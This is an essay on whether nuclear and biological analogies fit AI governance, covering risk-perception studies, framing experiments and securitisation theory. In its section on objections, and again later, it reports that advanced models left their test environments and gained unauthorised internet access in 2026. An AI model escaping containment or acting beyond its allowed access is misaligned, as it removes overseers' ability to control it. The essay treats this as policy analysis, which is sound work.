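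Suppose a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first adviser will want to recover them, as she would missing plutonium, but the company still has its own copy and the thief can make more. Counting chips also helps less after the theft, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The second adviser will treat the theft as an outbreak and strengthen defences, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. His comparison is the better guide to the theft, but it gives little help to a government that fears a rival will gain a decisive military advantage from AI. The nuclear comparison is more useful in that case.

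### Who uses the comparisons, and for what

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, quotes their claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Khong's terms, they used the analogies only to judge the stakes. They didn't say that AI works like a bomb or a virus, or that governments should control it in the same way, which helps explain why so many people could sign.

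The CISAC essay objects even to that limited use. It compares today's AI threat to nuclear winter, the slow cooling and crop failure that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. The essay warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. This is a fair criticism of many speeches about AI, but less fair to the statement, which also mentions pandemics and doesn't say how fast a catastrophe would unfold.

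Proposals for an international AI agency also borrow a policy from nuclear history. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear plants. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the most capable AI projects would eventually need a similar agency with power to inspect systems and test whether they met safety standards. The next month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was favourable to the idea, though only governments could create such an agency. Law and Ho discuss what AI policymakers can learn from the IAEA's dual mission of promoting and controlling a technology.

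American officials have drawn nearly opposite advice from nuclear history. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the government race for advanced AI by funding a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called that year for an international AI treaty with inspections, explicitly modelled on the nuclear deals between Washington and Moscow. Wright was drawing on the 1940s and Khanna on the later Cold War, so the comparison with nuclear weapons can support either a race or a treaty.

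AI companies have made more practical use of biology. In September 2023 Anthropic published a set of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories, which require stricter security and safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

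Anthropic borrowed only part of the biosafety system. Two American government health agencies publish the manual that sets out the biosafety levels, while Anthropic wrote its own levels and judged its own models against them. A virologist also has a good idea of what Ebola does before handling it, whereas a company learns what a new model can do only by training and testing it.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

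Scholars have studied the nuclear comparison far more than the biological one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or recommended only that existing treaties and laws cover AI weapons.

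She sorted the works into four problem areas.

The works on a technology's early years mostly cover the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of international control after the war. One study finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had at best ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret. Another notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and argues that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals well behind.

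Most scholars of international security and strategy reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, and prefer "technology race". One group modelled such a race and found that spending on safety can raise the total risk, because a developer who feels safer may deploy an immature system sooner. The group also found that the race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

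Many writers on international institutions and agreements discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and most also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement. Several would rather have governments control chips than monitor software.

Works on domestic safety regulation discuss nuclear power stations more than bombs. One proposes requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks fall below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do. Hatz describes these works as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven rules.

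Her main argument is that the nuclear comparison has three uses even where AI and nuclear technology differ a good deal.

The nuclear analogy supplies concepts such as "mutual assured destruction", in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea as "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. The borrowed term makes it easy to see that the AI version threatens prevention rather than retaliation. But nuclear theory contains several concepts, and they lead to different forecasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating. Kluth observes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that players who meet repeatedly in this game can settle into stability. He thinks the AI race looks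 more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and may crash through miscalculation.

Nuclear history also provides warnings about policies that might fail for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to lock in the American lead. One study in the review concludes that an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead would look just as unfair to its rivals.

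The third use of these analogies is to make ambitious proposals respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people discussed handing the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international organisation, so anyone who proposes something similar for AI can point out that governments once considered it.

Hatz has a good answer to critics who think a list of differences is enough to discredit the analogy. But her sample can't show how often the analogy helps, because she searched for works that drew lessons from it, and people who found it useless had less reason to write one. The sample is also limited to English, so it leaves out work in Chinese, although Chinese scholars of arms control read some of the same texts, including an essay on AI arms control by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Widening the range of options also carries a risk that Khong would recognise, because a comparison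 that can make a bold treaty seem reasonable can also make a crash programme seem reasonable.

### Whether the analogy fits

Critics have five main objections to the nuclear comparison, and they are strongest when taken together.

AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that policy based on the nuclear comparison would put too much weight on weapons and too little on prosperity, and would raise false hopes that governments can stop models from spreading. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error", and finds it in the AI plans that the American and Chinese governments each released in July 2025. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* suggests comparing advanced AI with earlier information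 technologies.

Private companies build AI, compete for customers and decide for themselves when to release a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* draws one useful parallel with nuclear weapons: an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. But the nuclear field has no equivalent to selling a powerful capability to the public.

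People can copy an AI model, so inspectors cannot account for every copy the way the IAEA accounts for plutonium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards through further training.

The danger of AI is in dispute. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had recently reported that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Those reports alarmed Washington, but the essay argues that they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight, because the incidents were remote from most people's lives and had done no large-scale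 damage. Public alarm may also depend on how officials describe a risk, and psychologists have tested this in framing experiments.

The last objection is that people who make the comparison idealise nuclear control. According to the same essay, much of the success that admirers credit to treaties and inspectors came from superpower pressure, high costs and luck, and states determined enough to build a bomb generally succeeded. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* adds that President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the IAEA, was also meant to make nuclear technology acceptable and draw attention away from its military side. An "IAEA for AI" might do the same for AI companies, some of whose leaders favour the idea.

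Defenders of the nuclear analogy concede that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, holds that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, and that AI spreads so fast that traditional treaties may be too slow. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, admit that no analogy captures AI but keep the nuclear one for military systems. They think the stakes are comparable, and no other field has as long a record of hostile great powers agreeing on limits that each could verify. They also point out that AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison convenient but isn't evidence that it is accurate.

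The best reply to the objection that AI models are easy to copy is to apply controls earlier, before training. Nobody can count copies of a model, but inspectors might count the chips that a company needs to train one. One study in Hatz's review argues that, with preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as successful nuclear checks were. Another study favours chip controls but points out that chips emit no radiation for detectors to find, and that the danger from released weights has no nuclear equivalent. Chip controls therefore answer the objection only for models that companies have yet to train, and not for those already in circulation.

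The objection about private companies is weaker than it looks, because private companies run most US nuclear power stations under federal licences and inspection. This is a precedent for regulating firms through domestic law, though not for arms control. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it is for nuclear weapons, and should come first.

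The objection that officials idealise nuclear history is a stronger reason to avoid complacency than to abandon the comparison. An official who knows how close the superpowers came to war over Cuba in 1962 can still learn from nuclear history, and may learn more than one who thinks the treaties worked smoothly.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology has no such answer. Governments could restrict access to most nuclear technology because few people needed it at work. They can't do that with AI, which many people use at work, so any controls will have to target particular models, chips or capabilities.

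Several of these objections to the nuclear comparison are also reasons to prefer the biological one. Germs copy themselves too, and companies and universities worldwide work with them for peaceful purposes. Advocates of a treaty still tend to choose the nuclear comparison, perhaps because nuclear arms control has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not.

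## How the way a risk is described changes how people judge it

Comparing AI to a nuclear weapon suggests a policy and also transfers some of people's fear of the bomb to AI. Psychologists have spent half a century studying why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill as many, and how describing the same danger in different words changes how people judge it.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) grew out of a dispute about how to find out which risks a society will accept. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer this from people's behaviour by comparing the death rates and economic benefits of various activities. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things they can't easily avoid, such as the electricity supply. But people may put up with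 a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people directly instead.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The 76 volunteers, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, considered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns, X-rays and nuclear power. Some judged the risk of each item and others the benefit. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times the risk or benefit. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales, covering, for example, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether the danger is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

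The nine ratings overlapped heavily. If people thought a technology's dangers were new, they usually also thought that those exposed didn't understand them. The psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores, and found that two were enough. Later studies gave the two factors the form researchers still use. The first, dread, combines a lack of control, a gut feeling of horror, a high chance of death and the potential to kill many people at once. The second, unfamiliarity, which the psychologists called "unknown risk", combines newness, delayed or invisible harm, and poor understanding among scientists and those exposed.

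Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978. Nuclear weapons weren't among the 30 items, but Slovic included them in a longer list in later work. *Perception of risk* (1987) summarises that work. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had the highest scores for dread, while gene-splicing stood out more for unfamiliarity. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

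These judgments had little to do with annual deaths. The Oregon volunteers guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but many thought a disastrous year could bring tens of thousands of deaths. They ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a small group of professional risk assessors, who judged mostly by expected deaths per year, ranked it twentieth. An annual average is a poor measure of a danger that consists mainly of one rare disaster, and how much weight to give such a disaster is partly a question of values, so the public was not simply wrong.

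*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of the study with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 items by risk had changed little (the rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order). Two factors very similar to the original ones explained 84% of the variation in the nine ratings, and dread accounted for more of that variation than in 1978.

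| | Dread (7 = most) | Kills many at once (7 = most) | Controllable (7 = most) | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.28 | 5.97 | 2.19 | 64 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.49 | 6.00 | 2.68 | 34 |
| Handguns | 4.36 | 4.04 | 4.92 | 77 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.56 | 4.10 | 4.41 | 50 |
| Vaccinations | 2.57 | 2.56 | 3.71 | 20 |

Participants rated air travel as high as nuclear power for killing many people at once, but judged nuclear power almost twice as risky. The potential for catastrophe evidently isn't enough to make a technology seem very dangerous. Participants also saw flying as older and more voluntary than nuclear power, which may be why it worried them less.

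By 2013 nuclear power ranked tenth out of 30 for unfamiliarity, yet it still had the highest rating for dread. People can get used to a technology and still dread it. Neither study included AI. Frontier AI is new and hard for outsiders to control, so it might well score high on both factors. But many people now use chatbots at home and at work, so AI may become familiar much faster than reactors did.

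Advocates who stress that nobody understands AI may not make people see it as riskier. In the 2013 data, once the researchers had controlled for dread, people judged less familiar hazards to be less risky. Smoking and handguns, for example, are both familiar and deadly. But newness, considered separately, was associated with higher perceived risk, and 30 hazards are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping ratings with much confidence.

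A high risk rating did not reliably lead to a demand for action. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they judged highest, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship of that kind. Their participants rated handguns the most dangerous item but, on average, thought the current level of danger was about acceptable. The participants who had judged risks wanted cars to be nearly eight times safer. The individual figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest that a frightened public will not necessarily ask for new rules.

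### Why people neglect catastrophes they fear

The volunteers in these studies rated items on a list they were given. Without a prompt, people may hardly think about the item they dread most.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet most people seldom worried about it, whereas Fiske remarks that people with a cancer diagnosis at comparable odds would be considerably upset. Most people told pollsters they favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms (77%) but otherwise did nothing.

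People's mental images may be part of the explanation. When interviewers asked Americans to imagine nuclear war, most described ruined buildings and barren land in general terms, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human misery.

In the same year Howard Schuman and colleagues asked why people who feared nuclear war didn't name it as one of the country's leading problems. They found two main reasons. Respondents saw nuclear war as "something to worry about for the distant future", while unemployment and inflation were already affecting them. They also thought they could do nothing about it, which agrees with Fiske's finding that people didn't expect political action on nuclear weapons to have any effect. The fear has lasted. In a much later YouGov poll, 46% of Americans thought their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and most said they were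 worried about experiencing one. But polls that ask about worry probably record more of it than people feel from day to day.

Wiener (2016) calls this kind of neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the "tragedy of the commons", each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, gains by taking more, until little is left for anyone. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture Wiener gave at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that societies can overcome such tragedies by learning from experience. Fishing communities, for example, can see their catch shrink and agree on quotas. Societies have no such experience to learn from when a global catastrophe is rare.

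Wiener blames the neglect of catastrophic risks on psychology and institutions. People find it hard to imagine an event they have never seen, and their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The threat of lawsuits and penalties does little to deter those who create the danger, because the catastrophe might destroy the courts as well. He argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. He warns, however, that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so governments still need to compare the dangers.

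According to Wiener, experts worry more about rare catastrophes than the public does. With nuclear power in the 1970s, the public worried more than experts. This may be because reactors were a visible local issue that protests and planning disputes kept in the news, whereas people could dread nuclear war when an interviewer raised it and forget about it afterwards.

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine it. Publicity, including films, can make an event easy to imagine even for people who have never experienced it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe how the debate over gene-splicing became more heated as the more frightening scenarios received publicity. Scientists who discussed remote dangers out of caution may have made those dangers seem more likely.

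### A danger of 1% a year

Politicians have a further reason to put off dealing with a small annual risk, because most of the danger falls outside their time in office. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is 0.99^*n*. The probability of at least one catastrophe in that time is therefore 1 − 0.99^*n*.

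| Period | At 1% a year | At 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 40 years | 33.1% | 18.2% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 39.4% |

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a president who serves four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before it happens. Each of the next nine presidents has the same odds, but the chance that all ten avoid it is only 67%. Halving the annual risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points over one term and by about 15 over forty years. The president who pays for the precaution gets little of the benefit, and voters can't see whether it prevented a catastrophe.

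The average estimate in Pittsburgh was a one-in-three chance of nuclear war within a lifetime, which is roughly 1% a year if people had about forty years in mind. Nobody knows the true figure for nuclear war or for AI, and neither risk is likely to stay constant. For example, much of a decade's risk of nuclear war may fall within a two-week crisis between nuclear powers.

People's reactions depend on which of these figures they hear. In 1978 the same three psychologists told one group of students the tiny chance of dying on a single car journey and told another the risks of a lifetime's driving. About 10% of the first group said they would wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the second. Support for compulsory protection was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second. An adviser who restates "1% a year" as "one in three within forty years" adds no information but will probably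 get more attention.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the atomic bomb. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive. People alive now get most of the benefit, while later generations and other countries bear much of the risk, so each generation can find the weapons worth keeping until one of them suffers such a war. This argument depends on nuclear deterrence working fairly well in the short run. Historians still dispute whether it does, and if it doesn't, keeping the weapons is a bad choice for the present generation too.

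### The same danger in different words

The ratings of guns and reactors can't show that a description changes people's judgment, because guns and reactors differ in more than how they are described. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers run framing experiments, in which they describe one danger in two ways and randomly assign each person to read one version.

In the best-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. These options were the same as the first group's, but only 22% preferred the certain one. Officials who want people to accept a gamble may therefore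 do better to describe the options in terms of deaths rather than lives saved.

A pollster's choice of words can also determine whether people mention a distant danger. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick compared the usual survey question, about the most important problem facing the country today, with one about the most serious problem the world will face in the future if nobody stops it. People rarely mentioned global warming or the environment in answer to the usual question; about 1% did in one survey. About a quarter did in answer to the other question, more than named any other problem. A large majority also wanted the federal government to put substantial effort into such future problems. Schuman's respondents might have named nuclear war more often if he had asked about the future in this way.

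Even nuclear weapons don't always provoke the same reaction. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and identified several psychological effects that increase support for nuclear strikes. One is the affect heuristic, in which people rely on an immediate feeling instead of assessing the consequences. Another is psychic numbing, in which each additional victim matters less as the total rises. People may also judge a strike differently when they compare it directly with an alternative. Officials who liken AI to nuclear weapons to encourage restraint assume that the comparison will make people cautious, but nuclear weapons evidently didn't have that effect in some of these experiments.

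In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

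This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited time and money. A parliament that spends a session on extinction may neglect biased software even if voters care about it. The experiments also showed people only a few headlines, far less than they would see in months of news coverage, and took place before the 2026 incidents in which advanced models left their test environments.

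Hoes and Gilardi did not try to isolate the effect of comparing AI with nuclear weapons or pandemics. To isolate it, researchers could give everyone the same warning about AI, add a nuclear comparison for some people and a pandemic comparison for others, and ask which policies they supported. If analogies work as Khong described, people who read different comparisons should prefer different policies, even if they are equally worried. Few researchers, if any, seem to have run this experiment, so claims that the nuclear comparison wins public support for a treaty, or for a race, are still guesses.

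### Officials compared with the public

Most participants in these experiments are ordinary citizens, and experienced officials might be harder to sway. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave the same treatment to political elites and to members of the public. In nearly nine out of ten pairs, the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly in size, and they very rarely differed significantly in direction. Some of this agreement may be due to small samples of elites, which make real differences hard to detect. Kertzer also analysed 43 years of foreign policy surveys. He attributed many of the differences in opinion between elites and the public to the makeup of the two groups, including their education and sex, rather than to elites' expertise.

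Studies of sitting politicians suggest that officials, too, are swayed by how a choice is described. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers framed the choice, and they were more inclined than other citizens to persist with a policy on which they had already spent money. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis (2017) tested a small group of Dutch members of parliament, who departed from strict calculation in the usual ways, though somewhat less than other people did.

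But none of these politicians was making a real decision. A participant in a survey experiment reads a short text alone and answers within minutes, and a poor answer harms no one. A head of government hears from advisers who disagree, can ask for more evidence and has to deal with the consequences. When Burnham read that the AI Security Institute was "highly uncertain", he could ask the institute what it meant. Competing descriptions may also offset each other, which can't happen when a participant sees only one.

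Descriptions might affect leaders in office less than people in experiments, but they could also affect them more, because leaders are often hurried and tired and their advisers may share one comparison, as many of Johnson's did when they compared Vietnam to Korea. Experiments also measure opinions and hypothetical choices rather than government decisions such as creating an agency or signing a treaty. To find out whether a description changed an actual decision, researchers need records like those Khong used to study Vietnam.

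The way a risk is described can also influence leaders indirectly, through voters. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a military crisis and varied the information they gave about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied public opinion. A minister who is unmoved by a warning may therefore still act on it if enough voters are alarmed.

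## How a claim of extreme danger becomes grounds for exceptional measures

Before a government gains new powers, somebody has to argue that a danger justifies setting aside the usual rules, and enough of the right people have to agree. Public alarm alone isn't enough. Political scientists call this process securitisation, and most of them start from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach is known as the Copenhagen School.

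The three wanted to know how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival, not how large the threat really was. The death toll alone does not explain it. Road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans in 2001, and the attacks of 11 September killed about 3,000 people. Congress left the roads to the usual agencies, but three days after the attacks it voted to let the president use military force against those responsible.

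### From a claim to an accepted threat

The theory has five elements, all present in the American response to the 2001 attacks. A speaker, President George W. Bush, made the claim. The thing that had to survive, which the theorists call the referent object, was the United States. Bush said that the terrorist network al-Qaeda threatened its existence. He addressed an audience whose agreement he needed, above all Congress and the voters. And he asked for exceptional measures, meaning steps that the audience would normally refuse. His administration went on to hold suspects for years without trial at Guantánamo Bay, which few Americans would have accepted before the attacks.

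A claim can also fail if the audience rejects it, in which case the speaker has made only a "securitising move", according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. The 1998 book counts a claim as successful if the audience would now let the government take the emergency measure, even if the government never takes it. Acceptance is therefore hard to observe, and researchers are tempted to infer it from the measure itself. If they then use acceptance to explain the measure, their argument is circular.

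By this standard, Burnham's warning about AI in November 2026 was only a partial attempt at securitisation. He described a danger to the world, but he proposed a cabinet committee and a compact among the G20 countries, which are well within ordinary politics. Trump went further on fentanyl when he called it a weapon of mass destruction and gave the Pentagon a part in the response. Since he did so by executive order, the only audience he strictly needed was the officials who would carry it out. California's Senate Bill 53 set separate rules for catastrophic risks from AI, but legislators passed it in the usual way, which shows that governments can put a danger in a special class without claiming an emergency.

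Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list three conditions that help a claim succeed. The claim should follow the usual plot of security arguments, in which a threat to survival is near a point of no return but there is still a way out. The speaker needs authority with the audience. It also helps if the speaker can point to something people already find threatening, such as tanks on a border.

The nuclear analogy helps AI's critics mainly with the last of these, because people readily recognise a mushroom cloud as a sign of danger, whereas a data centre looks like a warehouse. Careful experts may have trouble with the plot, because an adviser who honestly admits to great uncertainty, as the AI Security Institute did, can't say where the point of no return lies.

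The need for authority excludes some people. Bertrand (2018) argues in *Can the subaltern securitize?* that certain people cannot be heard in this process, while others claim to speak for them. The Marshall Islanders are a plausible example. In 1954, after fallout had made some of them ill, they petitioned the United Nations to stop American nuclear tests on their islands, but the tests continued until 1958.

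### Balzacq's objection

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, thinks the Copenhagen School concentrates too much on the moment of speech. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* describes the School as assuming a receptive audience that merely gives or withholds its consent. Balzacq sees the speaker as more like a campaigner, who fits the argument to listeners' existing fears and to recent events. He also insists that some dangers, such as typhoons, exist whatever anyone says about them.

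Balzacq separates formal support, such as a vote in parliament, from the moral support of the wider public. In Britain, about a million people marched against war with Iraq in February 2003, and a month later the House of Commons voted for it by 412 to 149. Tony Blair had the formal support he needed and went to war without much of the public's moral support. He and Bush had also wanted the UN Security Council's backing but didn't get it. *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, examines which audiences a speaker must win over and why others matter less.

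Other scholars give the audience a still larger part. Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, treats its members as helping to define the threat and choose the policy. Van Rythoven, in *The Fragility of Fear*, points out that security arguments provoke many emotions besides fear, and that these often frustrate officials.

Balzacq's objection seems right, particularly for catastrophic risks. A speech about an atomic bomb would have meant little to most people in July 1945 and a great deal in September. But because his version includes the audience's mood, the speaker's power and recent events, researchers can use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards and to predict very few.

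### Claims made for humanity

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to macrosecuritisation, their term for claims that something larger than one state is under threat. This "referent object" may be a civilisation, a political creed or the human race. During the Cold War, for instance, American leaders spoke of defending the "free world", and dozens of smaller security claims, from Berlin to Vietnam, relied on that one. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on how China has aligned itself with such claims, covers the Cold War and campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change.

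No one holds an office from which to speak for humanity as a president speaks for a nation, and no world parliament can grant emergency powers as a national legislature can. Anyone who makes a claim on behalf of humanity must therefore persuade governments, each of which also has a nation to protect.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, centred his work on this difficulty. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a kind of security policy that would protect humankind from man-made threats to civilisation or survival. In his University of Toronto dissertation, defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), he asked why states so often fail to adopt such a policy. He died the following March, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

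Sears used the term macrosecuritisation failure for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do too little to reduce the danger. Sears counted a warning as successful only if states reduced the danger. This is a much harder test than that of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, who looked for acceptance of the warning.

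His explanation is that two stories about security compete for the attention of the great powers.

| | Protecting humanity | Protecting the nation |
|---|---|---|
| What must survive | Humankind, including later generations | The state and its people |
| Main danger | The weapon or technology itself | A rival that gains an advantage from it |
| Usual measures | Mutual restraint, resilience, some limits on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence, a lead over the rival |

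The same warning can give a government a reason to ban a weapon and a reason to build it first, as when a physicist says that one bomb will soon be able to destroy a city. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, an article on military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that some speakers in current debates portray these weapons as apocalyptic and others as indispensable to national survival. Efforts to regulate them have stalled or been contested.

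Sears named three conditions that decide which story prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power between states is. When it is shifting, a government may fear that it will fall behind if it holds back, and a powerful new technology makes that fear worse. The second is domestic politics, in which scientists, generals and companies all try to persuade decision-makers, some with much better access than others. The third is what leaders themselves believe, since they may differ over whether to fear the weapon or the rival more. States fail to act for humanity when these conditions lead the great powers to fear one another more than the common danger.

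He applied this to three main cases. He judged the international control of atomic energy, from 1942 to 1946, a failure after a promising start, and the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1968 to 1972, a success. He counted AI from 2014 onwards as a failure because the great powers had mostly treated it as a means to national supremacy. He also reviewed other dangers and judged that states had at least partly succeeded on nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole and nuclear winter, but had failed on climate change, species loss and the prohibition of nuclear weapons.

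Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a colleague at Cambridge, questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. By Sears's definition, which depends on whether the danger fell, the convention looks more like a failure. If so, all three of his main cases are failures, and comparing them with one another cannot show what causes failure. His wider list still contains successes for comparison.

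Belfield also suggests that Sears should have considered a successful case, the limits on ballistic missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972, during the Cold War. Both governments had national reasons to agree, as each feared an endless race between missiles and defences. The example suggests that a government protecting its own nation will sometimes accept restraint, so the two stories need not conflict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits this reading, since its supporters believed it made nuclear war less likely, and it preserved the great powers' lead.

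Sears's verdict on AI is old, and he reached it when the case had barely begun. He defended his dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before governments first met on the safety of advanced AI. The meetings since then wouldn't change his verdict by themselves, because his test was whether the danger had been reduced, not whether governments were discussing it.

### Lock-in and permanence

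Sears's theory explains why governments fail at the moment of choice, but it explains less well why they have kept failing for eighty years, even when the great powers were on good terms. Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, addresses this second question in the *European Journal of International Relations*.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* divides the history of the atomic bomb into two parts. The first is the Collingridge dilemma with a great-power rivalry added. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity at all. Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had built armies and alliances around the bomb, and giving it up had become hard. The second part is the bargain described earlier, in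 which each generation finds deterrence worth keeping because later generations will bear most of the risk.

Rendall, in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, had already condemned that bargain as exploiting people who can't object, and concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not acquire them.

Rendall thinks that climate engineering could follow the same course. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and keep burning coal because the spraying works. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures would soar. Such an interruption would be unlikely in any one year, so each government could reasonably leave the problem to the next.

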